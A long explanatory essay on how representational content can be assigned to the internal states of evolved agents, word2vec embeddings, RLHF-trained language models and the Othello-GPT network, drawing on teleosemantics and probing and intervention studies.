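In the one perfect agent that they describe in detail, some nodes carried information mainly about a single feature and others about several, and the amounts changed as its ancestors evolved. The agent's wiring reduces to eight logical rules, one for each active node apart from the sensors. Most of the rules are complicated, but the one for node 6 is short. Node 6 will be on at the next step if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 is on. So sensor 0, at one end of the row, can switch node 6 on, and node 6 then stays on until node 4 switches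 it off. Node 6 is a one-bit memory, but the rule doesn't settle whether it is a memory that *sensor 0 was on* or that *the block is on that side*.

Hintze and colleagues measured *R* separately for every node and feature. To calculate how much each node mixed features, they took the smaller *R* value from each pair of features and added these up. For example, a node that carries 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. Logic-gate agents mixed features least and recurrent networks most, and the kinds of agent that mixed them more coped less well with noisy sensors.

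### When a single node tells us nothing

Measuring one node at a time can miss information that two nodes carry together but neither carries alone. The same can happen with a node and a sensor. Suppose a block's direction and a sensor's current reading are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A node stores their exclusive-or, so it is on if the two differ and off if they match. The node is on for half of right-moving blocks and half of left-moving blocks, so by itself it carries no information about direction. But the node's state and the sensor's reading together determine the direction exactly, so *R* = 1.

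| Internal state | Bits about the world by itself | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a perfect sensor | 1 | 0 |
| Remembered direction | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of direction and sensor | 0 | 1 |

*Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) reports that people often describe *R* as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed". That description fits the remembered direction but not the exclusive-or example, where *M* is useless unless the agent's eyes are open. *R* also equals the information that *M* carries about *E* by itself, minus the information that *E*, *M* and *S* all share. The shared information can be negative, and it is −1 in the exclusive-or example. Hintze and colleagues say that it is mostly negative in evolved agents, so the agents' internal states usually carry more information in combination with the sensors than alone.

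Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found exclusive-or memories in agents that evolved to do a simpler task. Each agent received one random bit per step and had to report the bits it had received one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In 100 of 250 runs, logic-gate agents evolved to do this perfectly.

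In one of these agents, two memory nodes together predicted the oldest bit perfectly, but neither predicted it at all by itself. Suppose the agent receives a 1 and then a 0. One node stores the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1, and the other stores the second bit, 0. The exclusive-or of these two nodes is 1, which recovers the first bit. A one-time pad, a method of encryption, hides and recovers a message in the same way. Bohm and colleagues found that such indirect storage was not rare. They call the size of the smallest set of nodes that predicts a feature that feature's *fragmentation*, and in another perfect agent one output had a fragmentation of three.

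However, the encrypting node carries perfect information about whether two successive bits differed, because it is on when they did. It appears to carry no information only if we test it against each bit separately. The choice of which features to test therefore matters a great deal, especially as *Markov Brains* (2017) reports that the concepts represented in such agents are usually compound. Encryption also weakens the conclusion that information in logic-gate agents is neatly localised, because measuring single nodes would show zeros wherever an agent had spread a feature across an encrypted pair.

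### What would make a memory wrong?

Marstaller and colleagues say that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent, but *R* does not explain how. Suppose large and small blocks are equally common and the sensors don't distinguish them. One node is on for 90 per cent of large blocks and 10 per cent of small ones, and another does the reverse. *R* is about 0.53 bits for both nodes. If being on means *large*, the first node is right nine times in ten and the second is wrong nine times in ten, but *R* doesn't determine what being on means. Informational content in signalling games had the same problem, which functional content solved by taking payoffs into account.

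Albantakis also objects that *R* doesn't show whether the information affects behaviour, and that an observer has to choose the features in advance, so the information may be meaningful only to the observer. She adds that *R* reached only about 0.6 bits in the block-catching agents, although location, size and direction could have supplied about three bits. This is less of a problem than it seems, because *R* is an average over the whole fall, and no agent can have information about a block's size or direction at the start.

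Her own proposal is that information is meaningful to a system itself only if the system's parts affect one another in a loop and so form an integrated whole. She evolved agents on an easier block-catching task, and 13 of 50 runs reached perfect scores. Only six of those agents had feedback connections. She regards the other seven as cascades of switches with no point of view of their own, although they catch blocks just as well. But we can't tell from integration when a state is in error either, since a network could be highly integrated without having been selected for anything.

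Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers a theory that can supply the missing standard. It is a theory of states below the level of belief, and it begins with what a system does. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances.
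- Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it in the past has stabilised it, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of an organism.

According to Shea, internal states enable the system to perform its task functions by standing in *exploitable relations* to things in the world. The simplest is correlation, where a state's occurrence changes the probability of some condition. The correlation must hold for a single underlying reason across the region where the system operates, so that its past usefulness is a guide to new cases. Another is structural correspondence, where relations among states match relations among things, as in a map. A correlation determines content if it explains, without relying on any further correlation, how the system's internal workings enable it to perform its task functions.

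He illustrates this with a device that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. One internal register, *r*, correlates with the device's position, and another, *t*, with the power source's position. The device subtracts *r* from *t*, and the result sets its speed. If it is at 4 and the power source is at 10, the difference is 6, and the device moves until the difference is zero. If noise makes *r* three units too high, the device stops at 7. We can explain this failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the device's position. If the light also faded steadily along the line, *r* would correlate with brightness too. But brightness would explain the device's success only with the additional fact that brightness correlates with position, so *r* represents position.

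Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones qualifies as a task function because the best agents did it in all 80 conditions and thousands of generations of selection had stabilised it. The experimenters decided what would count as success, but not what any hidden node should correlate with.

Suppose a hidden node tends to be on when the block is large, and the gates that read it move the agent away. An earlier sensor pattern may have switched the node on, but that pattern helps explain the agent's success only because it tends to occur with large blocks. The node therefore represents *the block is large*. If it turns on under a small block, it misrepresents, even if every gate is working normally.

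On this account, an agent can fail without misrepresenting anything. If its neural network gets 77 of 80 decisions right, then in one of the three failures the network's internal states might have been correct and the agent too far from the block to reach it. We would have to examine those states to find out.

Shea's theory also doesn't require each state to have its own consumer. This suits evolved networks, where one node may affect several others and contribute to several tasks.

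Shea suggests a fallible test for choosing between candidate contents. We imagine making each correlation stronger or weaker, and see which change most affects the system's success. In a simulation, we could actually make these changes. For node 6, we could compare the effect of making it a more reliable record of sensor 0 with the effect of making it a more reliable sign of the block's position. Marstaller and colleagues intervened more crudely, forcing nodes on or off to find which ones made no difference to fitness.

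The test would not distinguish *the block is large* from *the block is one to avoid*, because in the original task all and only the large blocks were ones to avoid. Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind. His device's *t* could represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching, and nothing that happens to the device distinguishes the two. With the block-catchers, experimenters can change the task. Bohm and colleagues evolved agents that had to catch blocks of size 2, avoid blocks of size 4, and catch blocks of size 3 only if they were moving right. Size alone then no longer determines whether to catch a block, so a node could track a block's size without tracking whether to catch it, or the reverse.

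### Explaining the agents without representations

Some researchers think we can explain agents like these better without assigning contents to their states. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 for building robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connected directly to the world and to other layers, with no central processor using a model of the world. His view is less sweeping than his paper's title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title, quotes his later remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. It also quotes his complaints about the more specific assumption that a robot needs an objective model with an entry for each thing in the world. A one-bit memory that keeps an agent under a block is not a model of that kind.

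Marstaller and colleagues reply that robots without representations do well only at tasks that need no information about the past. That is a fair point about Brooks's robots, but even if a task needs memory, we may not have to explain that memory by its content.

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) presents the more serious challenge. Beer evolved agents to catch circles and avoid diamonds, using seven distance sensors and a network of neurons whose activity varies continuously. The best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials. It first centres itself under the object, then scans back and forth. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stays underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away.

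Beer analyses the agent's network, body and surroundings as one dynamical system, using equations for how each changes and affects the others. He thinks an internal state matters less for any content we might assign to it than for how it makes the agent respond to later inputs and what behaviour it makes possible. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark calls the analysis a tour de force and describes it as an attempt to extend such methods to behaviour that seems to call for a more traditional explanation.

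The agent always mistakenly catches a diamond that starts exactly above it. The body, the network and the scene are all symmetrical, so nothing can push the agent to one side rather than the other. This symmetry fully explains the mistake, so we don't need to suppose that any state misrepresented the diamond as a circle.

We can likewise predict every move of a logic-gate agent from its rules, without mentioning blocks. But the rules alone don't explain why this network makes 80 correct decisions when a random one makes far fewer, or why selection kept it. To explain that, we need to know how its states relate to the blocks. Beer could agree, since his equations include the objects too. According to Shea, content adds a way of grouping many different sequences of inputs and movements that lead to the same outcome. He contrasts this with the firing pin in a rifle, which moves whenever someone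 pulls the trigger. Saying that the pin represents the trigger's movement adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. Content adds more to the explanation of a block-catcher that succeeds from 20 starting positions, and would add more still for an animal with many ways of reaching its goals.

The usefulness of content can even change while a block is falling. In the last quarter of each fall, the only reliable information left in the memory of one of Bohm and colleagues' perfect agents was the direction in which to keep moving. A single node held this information and set the motors, so it is a good candidate for a state with the directive content *go this way*. But the agent no longer had any record of the block's size. Its sensors were off both when it was staying under a block of size 2, which fell past the gap between them, and when it was avoiding a block. By then, catching and avoiding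 differed only in where the agent was relative to the block. If it was in the wrong place, an earlier state may have misrepresented the block, but the agent no longer had any state about the block's size that could be wrong.

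## Word embeddings: content fixed by training

Selection gave the block-catching agents their memories, but engineers make most neural networks by repeatedly adjusting a single network to reduce its errors. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, is one of the simplest examples. It gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until they are good at predicting which words appear nearby. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. If content depends on function, whether the vector for "milk" represents milk depends on what the vector is for, and on whether training can give it a function at all.

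### Predicting the neighbours

In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained word2vec on about a billion words of news, assigning 300 numbers to each of 692,000 words. In the skip-gram version, the program pairs each word in the text with its neighbours. "The cat drank warm milk" yields the pair *milk* and *drank*, among others.

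Every word has two vectors, a word vector *w* used when it is the middle word and a context vector *c* used when it is a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy (2014) suggest a reason in *word2vec Explained*. The word "dog" rarely appears near another "dog", so that pair should get a low score. With only one vector per word, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which can't be negative.

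To score a pair, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives *w* · *c*. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the pair came from the text.

If the program saw only real pairs, it could get a perfect result by making all the vectors large and identical. So for each real pair it also draws *k* random words, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ, and treats them as false neighbours. This is called negative sampling. Mikolov and his colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small collections of text and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. For each real pair, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

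log σ(*w* · *c*) + log σ(−*w* · *n*₁) + … + log σ(−*w* · *n*ₖ)

The sum is large when the real neighbour has a high score and the random words have low ones. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the adjustments. Each pair has an error *e*, which is its probability minus 1 if the pair is real, and its probability minus 0 if it is random. With a step size η, the program then makes two changes:

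- new context vector = old context vector − η × *e* × *w*
- new word vector = old word vector − η × (the sum of *e* × context vector over all the pairs)

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the real neighbour of "milk" is "drank", the one random word is "senate", and η is 0.5, which is far larger than usual.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word vector of "milk" | (1, 0) | (0.84, 0.25) |
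| Context vector of "drank" | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| Context vector of "senate" | (0.5, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
| Probability for *milk, drank* (real) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Probability for *milk, senate* (random) | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The errors are 0.50 − 1 = −0.50 for "drank" and 0.62 for "senate". The first number in the vector for "milk" becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.84, and the second becomes 0 − 0.5 × (−0.50) × 1 = 0.25. Rong compares the effect of many such steps to strings that pull each vector towards its neighbours' vectors until they all settle. "Milk" and "cheese" share many neighbours, so their vectors settle close together.

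If we take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain" and add "France", the nearest vector is that of "Paris". Mikolov and colleagues' best skip-gram models correctly answered about 61 per cent of a test of such analogies, in which the search excluded the words in the question. Goldberg and Levy end their explanation of the method by saying that they "don't really know" why it produces good vectors.

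They soon made progress. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed what the scores tend towards. If the vectors are long enough and the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, the best possible score for a pair is:

*w* · *c* = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*))] − log *k*

The fraction compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "drank" turns up near "milk" eight times as often as it would by chance, and *k* is 5. The score should then be log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47, which σ turns into 0.62. This is the right probability because the program draws about five random pairs of "milk" and "drank" for every eight real ones, so about 8/13 of the pairs, or 0.62, are real.

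### Can training give a vector a function?

On a strict selected-effect view, training can't give a word vector a function. Word2vec has one vector for "milk", which, unlike a heart, has no rivals and no descendants. The program also calculates from the error which way to move the vector, rather than trying out changes and keeping the ones that work.

Justin Garson has a wider view, on which an item can get a function without being copied if it outlasts its rivals because of something it does. His main example is the young brain, which forms more connections than it keeps. He requires the items to belong to a population in which the fate of one affects the others, since otherwise the rocks on a beach would have functions whenever hard rocks outlast soft ones. Such a population is hard to find inside word2vec, which changes its vectors but never discards one in favour of another. Versions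 of the method did compete, however, since Mikolov and his colleagues tried several ways of drawing the random words and kept the one that gave the best results. On Garson's view, this might give a function to the method, but not to the vector for "milk".

Learning by feedback, one of Shea's stabilising processes, needs only a history in which the results of a disposition helped to create or reinforce it. Training seems to qualify, because a training step leaves the vector almost unchanged when the errors are close to zero, and the program would have changed the same numbers if they had predicted the neighbouring words badly. So we can explain why the vector has these numbers by citing what they do.

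This can't be quite enough, though. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point and would have kept rolling anywhere else, but nobody thinks being low is its function. One difference is that word2vec is itself a device for reducing prediction errors. People wrote it to do that and kept using it because the resulting vectors were good. If that separates the vector from the marble, then the vector's function comes partly from the function of the program that made it.

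We could also ignore the training and ask what people want the vectors for. Mikolov and his colleagues say they care only about getting good vectors, not about whether the method approximates the true probabilities of neighbouring words. Reducing the training error was therefore only a means to getting good vectors. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper, argues that purposes like these are the better basis for content in AI systems. A system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

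The paper attributes to Hurshman the objection that engineers can't intend anything for components they know nothing about. Nobody at Google, for example, had a plan for the second number in the vector for "milk". The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea, and the paper holds that this goal is enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates.

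The example is persuasive, but it's less clear what to say about a component that fails. If a component has a function only because it contributes to the system's purpose, a broken component that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. Cummins's definition had the same problem. The paper's answer is that such a component fails to make its *characteristic* contribution. We can find out what concrete characteristically contributes by looking at other batches. But a network may have only one component of a given kind, and then the obvious comparison is with that component's own past. History may therefore be harder to avoid than the paper suggests, although it could be a history of use instead of training.

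Researchers who study the insides of AI models usually want to explain why a model does well or badly at what people use it for now. The paper's strongest point is that content based on training may not help them much if the training rewarded something else.

### A machine that makes scale models

Even if word2vec as a whole has a function, we still need to explain how the vector for "milk" gets a different content from the vector for "senate", since the same program made both. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a machine, invented by the philosopher Dan Ryder, that shows how this could work. The machine makes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. If you put in a brown hat, you get a small plastic hat.

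What the small hat represents depends on the object that went in, which Ryder calls the template, and on the machine's design. The model represents that particular hat, even if the machine has never copied a hat before. The machine is supposed to reproduce shapes and not colours, so a white plastic model doesn't misrepresent the brown hat as white, but it would misrepresent the hat's shape if a fault in the machine gave it a bent brim. Ryder uses the machine to explain his theory of the brain, in which evolution designed the cortex to build models of whatever regularities it encounters.

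In word2vec, the template for the "milk" vector is the set of places where "milk" occurs in the text, and the program's design determines which features of those places the vector is supposed to match. Skip-gram treats left and right neighbours alike, so the vector isn't wrong about word order, just as the plastic hat isn't wrong about colour. But if "milk" occurred only a few times, mostly next to "senate" by chance, the vector could misrepresent how the word is normally used. The vector's function is derived, like the bee dance's. No earlier vector had the job of matching the contexts of "milk", but the program has the general job of matching each vector to its word.

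One difficulty is that a corpus is also a sample of a language. If "milk" appears mainly near "prices" in the news, its vector may be accurate about the news but not about English. The hat's template was obvious, but word2vec's could be either the billion words of news or the language they came from, and the program's design doesn't clearly favour either. Engineers who intend to use the vectors on other texts have a reason to say it was the language.

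### Mallory's analysis

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (*Mind & Language*), Fintan Mallory applies consumer-based teleosemantics to a particular algorithm for making embeddings. He argues that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. The vector for "milk" would then be about the word "milk" and the words that appear near it, not about cows.

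The smoke-alarm recipe leads to the same answer. The producer is the part of the program that adjusts the word vectors. The consumer is the part that multiplies a word vector by context vectors and turns the scores into probabilities. The program does not change the vectors when those probabilities are accurate, that is, when "drank" occurs near "milk" as often as the score implies, and likewise for every other neighbour. Levy and Goldberg's formula gives this condition exactly. Since a score can be slightly or badly wrong, it is natural to treat an embedding as more or less accurate rather than simply true or false.

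The consumer of word vectors can change after training. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) notes that people typically keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. The original consumer can't work without the context vectors. A search engine may then use the word vectors for a new purpose, to find words with similar meanings. Like the coin detector's move to Panama, this can change what counts as an error. "Hot" and "cold" have similar vectors because they occur in much the same contexts. That similarity is correct if the vectors represent contexts, but it is a mistake if they now represent which words could replace each other in a search.

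In the announcement of a talk with the same title, Mallory (2023) mentions two related debates, one about how far intentions determine the functions of artefacts and the other about which parts of a neural network we should count as its representations. The second matters because he distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. Geometry suggests why we need some such distinction. If we rotate all the word vectors and context vectors by the same angle, the numbers in them change but every score stays the same. For example, a quarter turn changes (0.84, 0.25) into (−0.25, 0.84), and the program predicts exactly as well as before. The success of the predictions therefore gives us no reason to assign a content to the first number on its own.

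A direction in the space of vectors is a better candidate for a feature. Suppose moving in a certain direction always raises the scores for "she" and "her" and lowers those for "he" and "his". Each embedding represents the contexts of one word, but this direction might represent a difference between contexts that many words share. By the same reasoning as before, the feature would be about the pronouns in the text, not about women and men.

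Mallory also argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. If we take the scoring step as the consumer, the vector for "milk" directs it to give "drank" a high probability and "senate" a low one. The objection that every representation would then be a pushmi-pullyu applies here too. But the scoring step does the same thing with every vector it receives and has no goals to combine with them, so an embedding during training is at least as good an example as the frog's X. The description seems less apt for the same vector stored in a file before anyone has found a use for it.

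Finally, he argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations of embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. In a bee dance, changing the angle changes the direction in which the dance sends other bees, by the same rule for every dance. Levy and Goldberg's formula gives embeddings such a rule. If we add a vector *d* to any word vector, its score with each context vector *c* goes up by *d* · *c*. An increase of 0.69 (log 2) always means that the context word occurs twice as often as before, relative to chance.

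The formula also helps explain why adding vectors gives sensible results. Mikolov and his colleagues point out that the sum of two word vectors corresponds roughly to the product of their context distributions. A neighbouring word scores well on the sum only if it is likely to appear near both words, so "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River".

The step from "king" to "queen" matches the step from "man" to "woman", but we can explain this without supposing that the vectors represent kings and queens. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the pattern from a mathematical model of how often words occur together. Their model also explains why the pattern survives even if researchers remove from the corpus all the word pairs that make up the relation, such as *king, queen* and *man, woman*. The program can therefore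 get its analogies right by matching contexts.

### From words to the world

Large language models also turn words into vectors, but they adjust each vector to suit the rest of the passage and predict what comes next. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether these models' internal states can be about things outside language. The problem comes from one Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, and it seems you would never find out what any of them stood for.

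Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state needs two things to connect it with the world. The first is a flow of information. They argue that language models have this indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text interact with the world. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. The second is a function that concerns the world, so that a state can be wrong about it. Predicting the next word, which they call a model's *proximate* function, isn't enough, because the only standard it sets is whether the predicted word was right. They therefore look for an *ultimate* function, something the model is supposed to achieve by predicting words.

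In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a language model's answers after its initial training, using criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. They then adjust the language model to raise the predicted ratings of its answers. Since truthful answers tend to get higher ratings, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and that it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They don't claim that the model understands anything.

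Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument implies that training a network on pictures doesn't necessarily make its states about the world in the relevant sense. They deny that the states of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, are about the world in this sense, because its training rewarded it for finding the right caption in a batch, not for accuracy about what the picture shows. This is an odd consequence, since many people would say that CLIP has more contact with the world than a model trained only on text.

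Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that human feedback changes a model's task, and gives an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, so people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that has only learned to predict text still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word, but a model with the task of giving true answers fails if it gives the same answer.

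It is less certain that feedback gives a model that task. A rater who hasn't heard about the move will reward "Warsaw". Whenever raters approve of a false answer or reject a true one, the adjustments follow their approval, so one could argue that the model's function is to produce answers that raters approve of. This is a version of the horizontal problem about the magnetic bacteria. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters approved of "Warsaw" in the past mostly because it was true. They could add that the engineers asked for truthfulness and would correct a rater who kept getting capitals wrong. The second reply is good, but it relies on what the engineers want, not just on what the feedback did.

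| Source of the function | What the answer should be | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | The likeliest next word | Correct |
| Feedback, if it selects for truth | The actual capital | Error |
| Feedback, if it selects for approval | An answer that raters accept | Correct until raters hear the news |
| Deployment to answer factual questions | The actual capital | Error, however people trained the model |

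Williams mainly objects to inferring the content of a model's internal states too quickly from its task. In several language models, the vectors for colour words form a pattern that partly matches the similarities between the colours. But a pattern can match many things by accident, and this one might match the colours only because people's use of colour words matches them. Williams therefore requires that the model *exploit* the match. The relations between internal states must affect what the model does next, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world.

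There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", the model moved towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it moved towards "Mogadishu". This resembles the word2vec analogies, except that here the model does the addition itself. The researchers' intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

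The second condition is harder to establish. Texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the pattern of real capitals can differ from the pattern of which words occur together. Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal vectors to fit one pattern or the other more closely, to see which change improves performance more. We would have to measure performance by likelihood for a model that only predicts text, and by truth for a model with a truth-telling function. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they pushed two models' internal states away from the correct latitude and longitude of cities. The models then got worse at naming the country each city was in. But neither model had been trained with human feedback, and the researchers didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the pattern of word use. So feedback may give a model's answers a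 function that concerns Poland without settling whether any particular vector inside the model represents Poland.

### Does the theory assume a user?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more general objection to teleosemantics, which assigns content to states that some mechanism already uses to guide what it does. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, and that the theory may be right about which content a state has. But Wu argues that teleosemantics can't cite an organised use of states to explain how a physical system *first* comes to have representations, because that organisation is part of what needs explaining. The same objection would apply to anyone who explained a language model's first representations by citing how the rest of the model uses them.

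Word2vec suggests an answer. Before training begins, the scoring step is already there, multiplying random vectors together, and we can describe this arithmetic without mentioning content. Training then changes the vectors until the arithmetic gives good predictions, and on Mallory's view they now represent contexts. So the scoring step, which is the consumer, existed before there was anything for it to interpret. Engineers with thoughts of their own put it there, but the robots that signalled with blue light began with random controllers, and neither the senders nor the receivers had an organised use for the light until selection produced one.

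Wu would probably not accept word2vec as an example, because Wu classes embedding vectors as *statistical encodings*, which compress patterns in data, and asks about a more demanding kind of state. The system must use such a state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. An embedding in a file doesn't meet the second requirement, since nothing there registers a mistake. The case is less clear during training, because the program calculates and corrects its own errors. But if the system itself must be able to register the error, the frog's X may not meet the requirement either, since a frog that has just swallowed a lead pellet will snap at the next one.

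## A network trained on Othello moves: testing claims about internal states

It is hard to check what the vectors inside a language model represent, because nobody can list everything its training text is about. A board game makes this much easier. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello and then looked for the board position in its internal states. The moves determine the position, so the researchers could compare those states with the actual board on every turn.

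Othello has an eight-by-eight board, with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. Black and White take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the new disc and the one on E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6.

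The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It has eight layers, each of which computes 512 numbers, called activations, for every move so far. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict each next move in 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. These games contain no strategy to learn, so the network can only get better at telling which moves are legal. If training can give a network a function, this network's function is to tell which moves are legal.

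On games outside its training set, the trained network's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising particular games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its first choice was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

### Reading the board from the activations

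A probe is a second, much smaller model trained to predict something from a network's activations. The probes in this study used the activations at one layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues trained them on positions where the answer was known and tested them on others, without changing the network.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each option. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than their 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes have an extra layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways. Their error rate fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer of the trained network, but never below 25.4 per cent on the untrained one.

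The comparison with an untrained network matters because even that network's activations preserve some record of the moves. A powerful enough probe could work out the board from that record by itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. Since the nonlinear probes did badly on the untrained network, training must have put the information into a form that is easier to read.

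### Changing a disc

To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the predicted moves. This is called an intervention. Suppose that after Black's opening at C5 we alter the activations until the probe reports that D5 is still white. If later layers use the information about D5, the predictions should change as follows:

| White's move | On the real board (D5 black) | On the altered board (D5 white) |
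|---|---|---|
| C4, E6 | Legal | Legal |
| C6 | Legal | Illegal |
| B5, D3, F5 | Illegal | Legal |

Li and colleagues tried this on 2,000 positions, changing one square in each. They adjusted the activations in small steps that made the probe more likely to output the square's new state, and got the best results when they adjusted five successive layers. If the altered board had, say, five legal moves, they compared these with the network's five highest-rated moves, counting the illegal moves among the network's five and the legal moves missing from them.

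In the first 1,000 cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged by the altered board. After the intervention, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors. Every illegal move in the top five takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6 per cent of positions had any.

No legal game can reach the other 1,000 altered boards, such as the one with a white disc on D5 after Black has played C5. For these boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This helps to show that the activations represent the board and don't just summarise the moves. Normally we can't separate the two, because the moves determine the board. But no series of legal moves leads to these boards, so the altered activations can't be summarising one, yet the predictions still fit the boards.

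The effect of a single change may not last. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4 at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers.

### "Black or white" against "mine or yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could read this representation when trained to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), instead of by its colour.

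| Method | Options for each square | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the square's most common state at that stage of the game | Black, white, empty | 38.2% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

An error rate of 25 per cent is about what we would expect from a probe that always recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc, since on average about half the squares are occupied. The linear probe can't do much better than guess the colours because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A disc's colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't compute an exclusive-or.

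Nanda and colleagues' intervention was simpler too. They added one fixed vector to the activations to turn "yours" into "mine", which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The older method, based on colours, reduced it to 0.12. The interventions alone don't establish which content is right, because on any particular turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner.

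The rules of the game give a better reason to choose ownership over colour. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the current player's, whichever colour each player has. A state that tracks ownership therefore explains the network's success directly, while one that tracks colour explains it only if we add whose turn it is. On Shea's theory, this favours *the current player has a disc on D5* over *there is a black disc on D5*. The network's wiring also supports this reading. Some of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier moves, collect it only from the current player's moves, and others only from the opponent's.

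This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the later layers aren't linear and might not read the activations as a linear probe does. Nanda and colleagues also warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. Suppose a network that calculates gravity contains a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Newton's law uses the square, so the second description may be more natural for that network.

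"Mine" also needs some interpretation. Nanda and colleagues define it by odd and even moves, but an Othello player with no legal move has to pass, and the network's vocabulary has no token for a pass. After a pass, the odd moves belong to the other player. A state that tracked only odd and even moves would then assign every disc to the wrong player, so one could use such games to test whether the network tracks odd and even moves or whose turn it is.

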